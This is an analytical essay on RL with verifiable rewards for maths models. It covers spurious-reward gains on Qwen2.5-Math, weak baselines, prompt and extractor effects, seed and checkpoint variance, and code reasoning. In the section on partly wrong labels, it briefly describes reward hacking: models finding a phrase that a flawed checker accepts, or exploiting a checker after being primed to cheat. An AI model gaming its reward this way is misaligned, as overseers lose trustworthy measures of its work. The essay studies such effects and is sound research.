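The random reward serves as a control, since the model completes training without receiving any information about which answers are right. It still gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, about 74% of the gain from training with ground-truth rewards. So for this model and this test, most of the improvement that a researcher would normally credit to correct labels can happen without them.

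Correct labels may have contributed more than the 7.7 points separating the ground-truth run from the random run. The subtraction assumes that both runs gained their first 21.4 points in the same way, but they ended with different mixes of reasoning styles. The comparison also doesn't show what caused the gains, because repaired formatting, a useful habit from pre-training or memory of the test problems could raise the score under any of the rewards.

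The control is still useful. If a new reward produces a 20-point gain on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a random reward might have done as well. Shao and colleagues recommend in their ICML summary that researchers routinely run spurious rewards as a baseline.

### Other model families

Shao and colleagues gave eight more models the same training: two general Qwen2.5 models, four Llama 3 models (two sizes, each as a base and an instruction-tuned version), and two OLMo 2 models from the Allen Institute for AI. One of the OLMo models, marked SFT, had already learned from written examples to follow instructions. The table gives MATH-500 results for five of the eight.

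| Model | Untrained score | Effect of the rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6% | Clear gains from all four non-random rewards |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.0% | Clear gains from all four non-random rewards |
| OLMo2-7B | 9.0% | Clear gain from ground truth only |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 21.4% | Clear gain from ground truth only; falls with format and incorrect labels |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.8% | Gains from informative rewards such as ground truth |

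The paper reports 18 changes in score, covering Qwen2.5-7B, OLMo2-7B and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct under each of the five rewards and under one-example training. Scores fell in eight of the 18 results, mostly on the OLMo and Llama models, and the largest drop was 11.5 points. The largest gain was 34.4 points, on Qwen2.5-7B. Spurious rewards therefore often made models outside the Qwen family worse.

A low starting score doesn't explain which models benefit. OLMo2-7B started at 9.0% and had far more room to improve than Qwen2.5-Math-7B, yet only correct labels helped it much. Models from the same family tended to respond alike, and Shao and colleagues conjecture that similar pre-training data is the reason. That fits the results, but models in a family also share an architecture and much of their training recipe, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

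The experiments also included three models that had already been through reinforcement learning. Two Qwen Instruct models barely improved under any of the rewards tested, including ground truth, perhaps because their earlier training had produced the gains available. Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B behaved much like the Llama model it was built on.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the central part of the experiment with the same set-up and found the same pattern. Random rewards and incorrect majority-vote labels noticeably raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They did little for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and eventually made it worse. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct gained only slightly. The basic finding is therefore fairly secure, whatever its explanation.

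The claim that only Qwen models can benefit is less certain. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen et al. (2026) argue that spurious rewards can improve performance outside contaminated settings, and *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty checkers, cites their work as evidence of gains on non-Qwen models.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo 2 with random rewards on prompts that had a string of random tokens in place of a maths problem. In one condition, the string followed an instruction to solve the maths problem and show the reasoning. In the other, it stood alone. After 500 steps, accuracy differed sharply between the two conditions, and the same pattern appeared with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Since both conditions used random rewards and random tokens, the difference must have come from what the instruction led the model to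 write.

The paper's explanation is that a prompt can draw out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce. It also found that two versions of OLMo 2 changed by different amounts when given the same rollouts and random rewards. If the explanation is right, a model's family matters less than whether the model already does something useful when given a maths prompt. Qwen2.5-Math would then be an extreme case of a more general effect. That seems more likely to me than an effect limited to one company's models, though most of the large, repeatable gains so far have been in Qwen models.

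### Majority votes and test-time training

Majority voting needs no external labels, so it has attracted interest as a way for models to train themselves. The majority answer can be much more reliable than any single attempt. For example, if a model gives the right answer to a problem 40% of the time and no single wrong answer more than 20% of the time, the right answer will usually win a vote among 64 samples. But if the model's most common answer to a problem is wrong, the vote will usually select that answer and training will reinforce it.

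On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training with the majority-vote reward raised the score nearly as much as training with ground-truth labels. Training only on the majority votes that were wrong still raised it by 24.1 points, so the majority-vote gain doesn't show that the votes were accurate enough to replace the labels. Accurate votes may have helped, but a researcher can't infer that from this model's score.

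Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had already published a version of the idea, called test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL). TTRL trains on the test questions themselves, without their answers, and takes a new majority vote as the model changes. Shao and colleagues trained on separate problems and fixed the majority-vote labels before training began. Scores from the two methods are therefore not directly comparable.

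Shao and colleagues re-ran TTRL on all ten of their models, using the original code and settings. The Qwen2.5-Math and Qwen2.5 models improved strongly, about as much as with ground-truth rewards. The Llama and OLMo models often gained nothing. The researchers had found much the same split between model families when they re-ran one-example training.

These re-runs probably understate what the methods can do on other models. For TTRL, the team lacked the computing power to search for good settings on each new model. For one-example training, they left out the entropy bonus and used the sail problem on every model, although Wang and colleagues had said that different models might need different problems.

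Such choices can matter a great deal. In Shao and colleagues' one-example run, Qwen2.5-7B reached 54.8% on MATH-500. When they tested the trained copy that Wang and colleagues had released, it reached 71.2%, which is 16.4 points higher for roughly the same experiment on the same model. If Llama doesn't improve in one of these re-runs, that is therefore decent evidence that the method doesn't work on Llama without adjustment, but weaker evidence that it can't be made to work.

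### Labels that are partly wrong

Most real training data falls between perfect labels and random ones. Wang and colleagues tested part of this range in runs with 60% and 90% wrong labels, which reached 71.8% and 67.8% on MATH-500.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) offers a simple theory of when such errors matter. A checker can accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. In programming this happens all the time, since a set of tests that covers only a few cases will pass some faulty programs. Let TPR be the share of right answers that the checker accepts, and FPR the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The paper sums up the checker's quality as

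J = TPR − FPR

A perfect checker has J = 1. J matters because GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group average. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the expected reward is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. On average, a right answer's reward is above this by (1 − p) × J, and a wrong answer's reward is below it by p × J.

Take a problem that the model solves a quarter of the time, and a checker that accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. J is 0.7. A right answer earns 0.525 more than average and a wrong one 0.175 less. With a perfect checker, the figures would be 0.75 and 0.25. The errors shrink the push to 70% of its size but leave its direction alone. (GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which changes the sizes again but not the signs.)

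The theory therefore predicts three outcomes:

- If J is above zero, the model learns, and noise mainly makes it learn more slowly.
- If J is zero, there is no systematic push either way.
- If J is below zero, wrong answers become more common until they dominate.

Experiments on programming tasks with artificial noise reproduced the predicted boundary at J = 0.

Wang and colleagues' results look consistent with this. A random wrong label will rarely match anything the model writes, so FPR is close to zero. With 60% of labels wrong, the model is rewarded for right answers on the remaining 40% of problems, so J is about 0.4 across the whole set. With 90% wrong, J is about 0.1. J is positive in both runs, and the model improved in both, but less when J was lower.

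Shao and colleagues' results on Qwen2.5-Math-7B do not fit the analysis based on J. A random reward that accepts half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones has a J of zero, so the model should not improve. With incorrect labels, J is negative and the model should get worse. Instead, it gained 21.4 points with random rewards and 24.1 with incorrect labels. *Checking the Checkers* concludes that a strong prior, meaning the tendencies a model brings from earlier training, can override this analysis. It also points out that almost any reward may look useful on a benchmark older than the model.

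This makes the corrupted-label runs hard to interpret as well. The run with 90% wrong labels ended only 3.4 points above the sail-problem run with the unguessable label, in which no answer earned a reward. Most of the improvement may therefore not have come from the few labels that were still correct. A model that doesn't improve under random rewards would be a better choice for testing how much label noise RLVR can tolerate.

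Two other papers, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) and *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), have titles that make opposite claims about noise. Both claims can be true under different conditions. If noise halves the speed of learning, a long enough run may catch up with one on clean labels, while a run with a fixed budget will end with a lower score. *Checking the Checkers* lists the training budget, regularisation and the supply of legitimate rewards among the factors that determine whether a delay becomes a loss in performance.

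The kind of error also matters. Random mistakes give a model nothing consistent to learn, but many checkers repeat the same mistakes. When another language model does the checking, its verdict can depend on the order of the answers or the wording of the prompt. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* notes that such errors are neither uniform nor independent. An average J can hide them. For example, a checker with J = 0.7 over all answers might still accept nearly every answer that contains a certain phrase, and a model that discovers the phrase can earn rewards without solving the problems.

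Whether a model finds such a flaw depends on what it already tends to write, because training can't reinforce an answer the model never produces. According to *Checking the Checkers*, Llama-3.1-8B resisted this kind of reward hacking even after researchers primed it to cheat, while Qwen models of similar size did not.

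## Answer format, prompts and weak baselines

A gain is the trained model's score minus the untrained model's, so a low measurement of the untrained model makes the gain larger. The table gives MATH-500 scores that different groups obtained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B without further training.

| What the model received | Measured by | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Question in DeepSeek-R1's template | Liu and colleagues | 0.0% |
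| Shao and colleagues' set-up | Shao and colleagues | 49.4% |
| Question in Qwen's own template | Liu and colleagues | 50.6% |
| Question in Qwen's own template | Wang and colleagues | 51.0% |
| Four standard worked examples, then the question | Wang and colleagues | 59.2% |
| Four standard worked examples, then the question | Liu and colleagues | 61.6% |
| Zeng and colleagues' set-up | Zeng and colleagues | 63.6% |
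| The bare question | Liu and colleagues | 69.0% |
| The sail problem with a solution, then the question | Wang and colleagues | 75.4% |

Shao and colleagues' random reward brought this model to 70.8%, 1.8 points above its score when Liu and colleagues gave it the bare question. The groups used different settings, so small differences between rows mean little, but the choice of baseline can reduce a 20-point gain to almost nothing.

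### How a right solution scores zero

Most of these tests use a rule-based grader that extracts the boxed answer and standardizes its notation before checking it. If there is no box, some graders search the text for an answer and others give a score of zero.

A model that can do the mathematics may still be marked wrong because it doesn't box its answer, or because it repeats a phrase until it hits the length limit (3,072 tokens in Wang and colleagues' tests). It may also fail to produce a proper solution because the prompt is too unlike its training data.

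Wang and colleagues found that up to about 40% of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's responses on MATH-500 ended in repetition, as did up to about 20% of the 7B model's, but only about 2% of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's. This may partly explain the difference between Qwen and Llama in earlier experiments, since this Llama model had much less repetition to fix.

### Chat templates

A chat template is the fixed text that surrounds a question in the model's input. Qwen's maths template adds speaker markers and an instruction to reason step by step and box the answer. DeepSeek-R1's template describes a conversation in which an assistant thinks inside one pair of tags and answers inside another. A base model's training data may not include either layout.

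Liu and colleagues tested the Qwen2.5-Math models with both templates and with no template. On MATH-500, the 1.5B model scored 21.2% with the R1 template, 33.0% with Qwen's own and 61.8% with the bare question. Across five tests, the models' average scores were about 60% higher in relative terms with no template than with the usual four worked examples. The 7B model, for example, averaged 38.2% against 23.8%. Liu and colleagues guess that Alibaba pre-trained these models on questions and answers joined as plain text, so a bare question would look like the start of a training document.

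They then trained the 1.5B model with reinforcement learning from each of these starting points. With a suitable set of training questions, all three runs ended at an average of about 40%.

| Template | Average before training | Approximate gain to reach 40% |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 7.9% | 32 points |
| Qwen-Math | 24.2% | 16 points |
| None | 33.1% | 7 points |

The model reached about the same score with each template, so the gains differed mostly because some templates had lowered the starting score more than others. Liu and colleagues conclude that a template can destroy an ability that reinforcement learning then rebuilds, and that researchers should be more cautious about large gains from pure reinforcement learning.

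Rebuilding the model's performance is harder when the template is badly mismatched. With the R1 template, training on a narrow set of questions left the model at a lower plateau. With Qwen's template, training on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, gave the best final result and nearly doubled accuracy on the much harder tests. Deleting the template alone produces more than half of that gain, so the result is weaker evidence of transfer from easy problems to hard ones than the full gain suggests.

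### Rewarding the format alone

If training mostly fixes the format of the model's answers, rewarding format alone should produce most of the gain. Wang and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by giving a reward of 1 to any response from which the grader could extract an answer, right or wrong.

| Training problems | Reward | MATH-500 | Six-test average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 36.0% | 17.6% |
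| Sail problem | Format | 65.4% | 29.2% |
| 1,209 problems | Format | 65.0% | 28.7% |
| Sail problem | Correct answer | 72.8% | 35.0% |
| 1,209 problems | Correct answer | 73.6% | 35.9% |

On MATH-500, the format reward produces 80% of the gain from the sail problem and 77% of the gain from the full set. Averaged over six tests, these figures fall to 67% and 61%, because format matters less on some of the harder tests. Format training gave almost the same results with one problem as with 1,209, as one would expect if the problems themselves hardly mattered.

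The training signal from a format reward also runs out as the model learns the format, because fewer and fewer groups have mixed rewards. If a model boxes 60% of its answers, about 98% of groups of eight contain both boxed and unboxed answers, but at 97% only about 22% do. The correct-answer reward still separates correct responses from incorrect ones after that point.

Before training, about 60% of the model's MATH-500 responses contained a boxed answer. The grader may have missed many correct answers in the other 40%, so Wang and colleagues had a second judge, the language model QwQ-32B, look for the correct answer anywhere in the response, boxed or not. The table tracks a training run on the sail problem.

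| Training step | Responses with a box | Rule-based grader | Second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.6% | 36.0% | 35.8% |
| 20 | 83.6% | 53.8% | 57.2% |
| 60 | 97.4% | 69.8% | 70.6% |
| 500 | 96.6% | 70.4% | 71.8% |
| 1,860 | 94.2% | 74.0% | 74.6% |

The judge found few correct answers that the other method had missed. At step 0 the two methods disagreed on 21 of 500 questions (4.2%), and the disagreements nearly cancelled out. In most of the responses without a box, then, the model had failed to give a correct answer, rather than solving the problem and forgetting the box.

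This rules out the simplest version of the format explanation, but a broader version is still possible. A response stuck in a loop has neither a box nor an answer, and the share of responses that ended in repetition was about the same as the share without a box, so these were probably mostly the same responses. If so, rewarding a readable answer would teach the model to finish its solutions, and some of those would be right.

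A rough calculation supports this. If nearly all the right answers at step 0 were in boxes, the model was right in about 60% of the responses it boxed (36.0 out of 59.6). If it had boxed every answer and kept that success rate, it would have scored about 60%, not far below the 65% that the format reward produced. By step 1,860 the success rate had risen to about 79%, so some of the improvement came from better answers. The comparison may understate that share, because the problems the untrained model finished were probably the easier ones.

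During one-example training, the score rose by 33.8 points in the first 60 steps, while the share of boxed responses climbed to 97%. Over the next 1,800 steps, that share fell slightly and the score rose by another 4.2 points, or 21 questions. Wang and colleagues take the later rise as a possible sign of better reasoning. They conclude that much of the gain came from format, but that the training also added something else.

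Several other interventions brought the 1.5B model to nearly the same score. Prompting with the bare question gave 61.8% with no training. Twenty training steps with only the entropy bonus and no reward gave 63.4%, but further training made the output random and the score fell to zero. Wang and colleagues suspect that this brief gain is also format repair. Training on the sail problem with the unguessable label gave 64.4%. None of these methods gives the model any information about right answers, so about 62% to 65% looks like a fairer baseline for this model than 36%. Measured from that baseline, training on one problem adds roughly 7 to 12 points, which is between a fifth and a third of the reported gain.

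### Prompts that work almost as well as training

Wang and colleagues also compared training with in-context learning, in which the prompt contains a solved example and the model's parameters stay fixed. Their example was the sail problem with a solution the model had written. On the 7B model, this raised the MATH-500 score from 51.0% to 75.4%, compared with 79.2% after training on the same problem. The six-test average rose from 22.4% to 37.4%, compared with 40.2% after training. One example in the prompt reproduced 84% of the average gain from training, and the prompted model beat the trained model on three of the six tests.

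The smaller 1.5B model benefited less from having the example in its prompt. Its MATH-500 score rose to 59.0% with the prompt and to 72.8% with training. The prompt gave about five-eighths of the gain that training gave on MATH-500, and less than half on the six-test average. The case that training adds something beyond a good prompt is therefore stronger for this model than for the larger one.

The choice of example also mattered. The four examples that the Qwen team supplies for this test brought the 7B model only to 59.2%, and the first alone brought it to 54.0%. That example slightly lowered the 1.5B model's score, to 34.6%. If an example only had to show the boxed answer format, all of them should have worked about equally well. The model's own solution may help because its style is easy for the model to continue, though the experiment didn't test that.

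A prompt can raise a model's score without containing any mathematics. In a post that accompanied Shao and colleagues' paper, the Spurious Rewards team replaced the usual instructions with lorem ipsum placeholder text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B then scored 19.4 points higher on MATH-500 than with Qwen's default prompt, and it also scored higher than with the prompts from two other research projects. The placeholder text can't teach mathematics, yet its effect was only two points smaller than that of 300 steps of training with random rewards.

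The random-reward result may not be just a prompt effect, since the same post reports that the main findings on spurious rewards held up under several prompts. A better prompt might also raise the trained model's score, so a fair comparison gives each model the prompt that suits it best. Comparing a well-prompted base model with a trained model on a standard prompt is biased against the trained model, whereas the usual comparison is biased in its favor.

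### Multiple-choice tests and the choice of extractor

Researchers also test RL-trained maths models on other subjects to see whether the training carries over. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, October 2026) measured how much of the apparent improvement on such tests comes from answer format. The study used publicly released pairs of models, each made up of a base model and the version trained from it by RLVR. It gave both models the same questions and scored the stored responses twice.

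The first score came from answer extractors copied from public code, some of which look only inside the box. The second came from a single extractor that applies the same rules to both models and accepts a clearly stated answer in a box or in the text. Lyu calls the difference between the two measured gains the "format gain".

On 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, the responses of Qwen2.5-7B and its RL-trained successor gave four quite different results:

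| Extractor | Measured gain from training |
|---|---|
| Two public extractors that read only the box | +30.6 points |
| Lyu's fixed extractor | +9.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math's extractor, which also accepts letters in the text | +1.0 points |
| OpenAI's simple-evals, which looks for a line beginning "Answer:" | −1.8 points |

The responses were identical in every row. With the box-only extractors, format accounts for 30.6 − 9.8 = 20.8 points, or 68% of the reported gain. Even the fixed extractor missed some of the base model's answers here, so the remaining 9.8 points probably overstates the benefit of training.

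Lyu repeated this on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge, three multiple-choice tests of general or scientific knowledge. Each comparison used one pair of models, one test, one prompt and one public extractor. The main result pools 46 comparisons in which the gain was clearly positive with the public extractor and the fixed extractor could read enough of both models' answers. The average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractor but only 4.0 with the fixed one, so 82% of the reported gain was format gain. The base models boxed 26.6% of their readable answers on such tests, and the trained models 58.3%.

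The fixed extractor might have made errors, so Lyu had two language models read a sample of 2,720 responses each and used a third to settle disagreements. This gave a format share of 77%. Including every comparison with a non-zero reported gain lowered the format share to 75%. These checks make the broad result fairly convincing for the models tested, though no human read the responses.

The 82% comes from multiple-choice questions outside mathematics, tested with Lyu's prompts on four pairs of 7B models from one research group (the SimpleRL models of Zeng and colleagues). It isn't an estimate for the group's published scores, which came from a different evaluation. Nearly all of it also depends on extractors that look for a boxed answer first; with Qwen2.5-Math's more permissive extractor, the share was 56%.

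The figure also does not apply to MATH-500. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, both the base and the trained models boxed 96% to 97% of the answers that the fixed extractor could read, and the format gain with box-only extractors was close to zero. Wang and colleagues' figure of 60% is consistent with this because it covers all responses, including those with no answer to read. In both studies, a Qwen model that reached an answer to a mathematics problem usually boxed it.

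The result also did not hold for a larger model. On Qwen2.5-32B trained with DAPO, the format share was 2.1%, with a 95% interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. Lyu had said before running the test that a share below 40% would limit the claim to models of about 7B and below. The 32B base model already boxed nearly every answer when asked, so training had little formatting to fix. With only one such pair, it is unclear whether size, the training method or the base model explains the difference.

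### Audits of published baselines

Two groups have checked whether such problems affect the literature. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu's 2025 essay, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, examined seven widely shared papers, including the one-example study, the spurious-reward study and three papers that reward a model for its own confidence. Most of the seven reported a score for the untrained model well below the one in Qwen's official releases or other standardised tests. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did when measured properly. The essay attributes the low baseline scores to factors such as prompt format, answer parsing and sampling temperature, all of which a researcher can fix without training.

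Qwen2.5-1.5B, the small general model, is an extreme example. Wang and colleagues measured it at 3.2% on MATH-500 before training and 43.6% after training on the sail problem. Lyu excluded the same base model from the main result because almost all of its responses ran to the length limit. A model that seldom finishes a response will score close to zero however good it is at mathematics, so a gain of 40 points from that baseline is very weak evidence that its mathematics improved.

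The audit weakens claims about the size of gains more than it weakens comparisons between rewards. Shao and colleagues started every Qwen2.5-Math-7B run from the same badly measured model, so a low baseline raised the apparent gain from random and correct rewards alike. It can't explain the 7.7 points between their final scores. It does make the percentage comparison flattering to random rewards. Measured from 49.4%, they achieved 74% of the gain from correct labels, but measured from the 69.0% that Liu and colleagues found with the bare question, they achieved about 19%. (The second figure mixes two test set-ups, so it is only a rough guide.)

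### Random seeds and the best checkpoint

Even a well-measured baseline has random error, which is large on small tests. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine models 20 times each on AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and MATH-500, changing only the random seed that controls which tokens the model samples. Scores varied by up to 15 points on the AIME and 13 on the AMC. (The paper also describes its spread of 5 to 15 points as a standard deviation. With 30 independent questions that cannot exceed about 9 points, so the larger figures are probably ranges.)

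If a single AIME run has a standard deviation of 6 points, the difference between two equally good models, each run once, has a standard deviation of about 8.5 points, so an apparent five-point improvement would not be unusual. Averaging ten runs of each model reduces that standard deviation to about 2.7 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on small tests. Wang and colleagues used eight, but some of the models in the audit had published AIME scores based on one run. One of these scores was Liu and colleagues' headline result of 43.3% on AIME 2024, or 13 of 30 questions.

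Changing the sampling temperature also moved scores by up to 15 points, and running the same model on different computing clusters moved one AIME score by 8 points. When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested published models under standard conditions, reinforcement learning on top of DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model gave little or no statistically significant improvement. Training Qwen2.5-Math base models produced larger gains, but the trained models often still scored below Qwen's own instruction-tuned versions. Some gains from RLVR may therefore be real, but the audit found the larger ones in the models whose untrained scores are hardest to trust.

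The choice of checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, adds another bias. Wang and colleagues saved one every 20 steps, tested them on the six benchmarks, and by default reported the one with the best average on those same benchmarks. Luck helps determine which checkpoint scores best, so it inflates the reported score. If a model's true score never changed and each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 50 checkpoints would look about 4.5 points better than it was. The untrained model is measured only once, so its score is not inflated this way.

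In the full-data run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the gain on AIME 2024 depends on how the checkpoint is chosen. The untrained model scored 12.1%. The checkpoint with the best six-test average scored 25.8%, a gain of 13.7 points, while the checkpoint with the best AIME 2024 score reached 34.6%, a gain of 22.5 points. On MATH-500, choosing by the six-test average gives 78.6% and choosing by the MATH-500 score gives 81.0%. This difference is much smaller because MATH-500 has 500 questions.

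Wang and colleagues say that choosing the best of many checkpoints doesn't affect their conclusions. For Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500 that is surely right, since a gain of 37 points is too large to come from picking a lucky checkpoint. The bias is more serious for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, whose six-test average rose by only 1.5 points with the sail problem, and it could account for much of that gain. Researchers can avoid it by choosing the checkpoint on a separate set of problems or by fixing the number of training steps in advance.

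## The habit of reasoning in code

Corrected formatting explains much of the early gain on Qwen2.5-Math, but training also changes how the model solves problems. Shao and colleagues compared answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and OLMo2-7B on MATH-500 and noticed that the Qwen model often wrote Python programs as part of its working, which they call code reasoning. The model had no code interpreter to run these programs, so when an answer included a program's output, the model had predicted that output token by token, like the rest of its text.

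In one problem, the model had to find the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3) in simplest radical form. It stated the distance formula, wrote a short program to apply it, and gave the program's output as 10.816653826391969, which is correct to 14 decimal places. It then simplified √117 to 3√13 by ordinary algebra, so it didn't need the program. In his Interconnects post, Lambert reports that OpenAI's o3, working without code, got about eight decimal places right on a similar example, and that a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model made an error at the fourth.

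The predicted outputs are not always right. When asked for 999 in base six, the model wrote a suitable program but gave its output as 4323 instead of 4343. Shao and colleagues changed the number to 1000, 998 and 100, and the model wrote similar programs and got all three right. They then reworded the question, asking how to express 999 objects using only the digits 0 to 5. The model recognized this as a base-six conversion but solved it without code. With this wording, it got 999 and 998 right but 100 wrong.

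Whether the model writes code therefore seems to depend on a question's wording as well as its mathematics. Shao and colleagues conjecture that its pre-training included many maths solutions with code, and that it writes code when a question resembles them. Lambert suspects the habit comes from synthetic training data made with the help of software tools. They cannot confirm either explanation without seeing the training data.

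### How often models use code, and how well

Shao and colleagues counted an answer as code reasoning if it contained the word "python". The table gives MATH-500 results before any reinforcement learning.

| Model | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% |
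| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% |

(The paper also gives 35.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B without code, but only 28.0% is consistent with its overall score of 49.4%.)

The two Qwen2.5-Math models are the only ones whose answers are more often correct when they include code. The other two models in the table write code in almost every answer and are less accurate when they do, although the OLMo figure without code is based on only ten answers. Qwen2.5-1.5B, OLMo2-7B and two Llama Instruct models never wrote code.

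Under format, majority-vote and incorrect-label rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's use of code rose to about 90% within 15 training steps. Under random rewards it rose more slowly but eventually reached 95.6%. Shao and colleagues attribute this rise to a bias in GRPO toward things the model already does often. Accuracy rose along with code use. With ground-truth rewards, code use also jumped at first, but then fell while accuracy kept rising.

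### How much of the gain more code can explain

Suppose training changed only how often the model used code, and left its accuracy with and without code as it was. If c is the share of answers with code, the score would be

score = c × 60.9% + (1 − c) × 28.0%

With 65% of answers using code, this gives the actual starting score of 49.4%, and with 90% it gives 57.6%. The extra code would add about 8 points, or 38% of the 21.4 points that the model gained from random rewards. At 95.6% code, the increase would be about 10 points. Even if every answer used code, the score would only reach 60.9%, compared with the trained model's 70.8%, so at least some kinds of answer must also have become more accurate.

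Shao and colleagues also sorted the 500 questions by whether the model used code before and after training. The next table does this for the random-reward run at step 150, when the score was 65.0%. (The counts follow from the paper's percentages and totals, since some of its printed group sizes don't add up.)

| Method before and after training | Questions | Right before | Right after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
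| Code, then code | 268 | 164 | 155 | −9 |
| Code, then words | 57 | 34 | 41 | +7 |
| Words, then code | 142 | 34 | 98 | +64 |
| Words, then words | 33 | 15 | 31 | +16 |
| All | 500 | 247 | 325 | +78 |

Questions that the model switched from answering in words to answering in code account for 64 of the 78 extra right answers, or 82%. Averaged over all five rewards, such questions account for 58.3% of the gain on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 78.7% on the 1.5B model. Shao and colleagues conclude that much of the gain from spurious rewards comes simply from drawing out the right strategy.

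The breakdown shows where the gain occurred, but it doesn't establish that the switch to code caused it. If a model used to repeat itself until it ran out of space and now writes a program and a final answer, it has both started using code and started finishing its answers. The breakdown counts the whole improvement as an effect of the switch to code.

At step 150 of the same run, the model used code on 410 questions, or 82%. That should have brought its accuracy to 55.0% under the fixed-accuracy formula, but its actual accuracy was 10 points higher, almost entirely because of answers in words. Code answers were 61.7% right, barely better than before training, while answers in words went from 28% right to 80%. Some of that rise is selection, because the model had already done fairly well on the questions it ended up answering in words. But its accuracy on those same 90 questions rose from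 54% to 80%.

After 150 training steps under any of the five rewards, the model was more accurate in words than in code. Code's large advantage before training may therefore be partly due to a fixable fault in the untrained model's answers in words.

Repetition is a good candidate. Qwen2.5-Math models are prone to it, and Shao and colleagues found that answers with code often avoid it. They trained models with a reward of 0 for any answer that repeated a string more than ten times and 1 for every other answer. This raised the scores of both Qwen2.5-Math models on MATH-500 and the AMC, while other models improved little or got worse.

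Unfinished answers could distort the comparison between code and words. With the default prompt, about 21% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers, or 105 of 500, lacked a readable final answer. As a rough bound, if all 105 were among the 175 answers without code, the model would have been right in 49 of the remaining 70, or 70%, which is better than its accuracy with code. The true overlap is probably smaller, but the gap between 60.9% with code and 28.0% without it is still poor evidence that the model reasons twice as well in Python.

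### Making models use more code

Code use could also correlate with accuracy because the model uses code on easier problems. To test whether code itself helps, Shao and colleagues forced every answer to begin with "Let's solve this using Python."

| Model | Change in points | Score when forced to start with Python | Score with usual prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | +24.2 | 60.4% | 36.2% |
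| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +15.0 | 64.4% | 49.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +10.0 | 13.0% | 3.0% |
| OLMo2-7B | −1.2 | 7.8% | 9.0% |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | −2.8 | 18.6% | 21.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −19.4 | 22.2% | 41.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | −21.6 | 15.2% | 36.8% |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | −28.6 | 8.2% | 36.8% |

This is decent evidence that code's higher accuracy isn't only due to the model using it on easy problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 322 questions right with the forced opening. If it did as well as before on the 325 questions where it already used code, it got about 124 of the other 175 right, or 71%, compared with 28% when it answered them in words.

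However, this model improves with many kinds of prompts. The lorem ipsum text raised its score by 19.4 points, more than the instruction to use Python did. The first version of the paper doesn't report how often the model wrote code after the lorem ipsum text, so both prompts may have helped by leading the model to reason in code, or the Python instruction may have helped partly for reasons unrelated to code.

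The Llama models had never written code on these questions, and forcing them to do so cut their scores by more than half. Qwen2.5-7B constantly used code without being told to, but did better without it. Writing a program without running it is therefore not a good way to solve maths problems in general, though it works for the Qwen2.5-Math models, presumably because they practiced it in pre-training.

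Shao and colleagues trained models with another spurious reward, this one aimed at the habit of writing code. It gave 1 to any answer containing the word "python" and 0 to all others. Within 20 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in more than 99% of its answers. The Qwen2.5-Math models gained at least as much as they had from the forced opening, and the other models improved little.

### Penalizing code

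If more code produces the gains from spurious rewards, blocking it should remove them. Shao and colleagues tested this by adding a condition to three of their rewards, so that an answer earned a 1 only if it met the original requirement and did not contain the word "python". The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B were mixed:

- With the format reward, the model no longer improved.
- With incorrect labels, it improved as much as before on MATH-500. On the AMC and AIME the gains were smaller but didn't disappear.
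- With ground-truth labels, it still improved.

The code explanation fits the format result well but not the incorrect-label result. The reward for wrong answers produced its full MATH-500 gain while penalizing reasoning in code, which was supposed to explain the gain. Shao and colleagues suggest that training may still have drawn out other useful behavior, such as less repetition.

They didn't report a version of this test for random rewards, and it would be hard to design one. A random reward given only to answers without code would no longer be random, since it would systematically favor answers in words. The evidence that code causes the gain is therefore less direct for random rewards, the most surprising of the rewards.

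Penalizing code reasoning often helped models that reason badly in code. OLMo2-7B-SFT got worse with the format and incorrect-label rewards alone, but it gained 8.9 and 5.5 points, respectively, when the penalty was added.

### Gains that don't come from more code

Shao and colleagues call code reasoning a case study, including in their 2026 revision, and state that it is not a complete explanation. The ICML summary says only that amplifying a habit that correlates with better performance can raise scores without teaching new reasoning skills. *Checking the Checkers* treats code reasoning as one of several competing explanations, alongside contamination and the general strength of the model, and leaves the question open.

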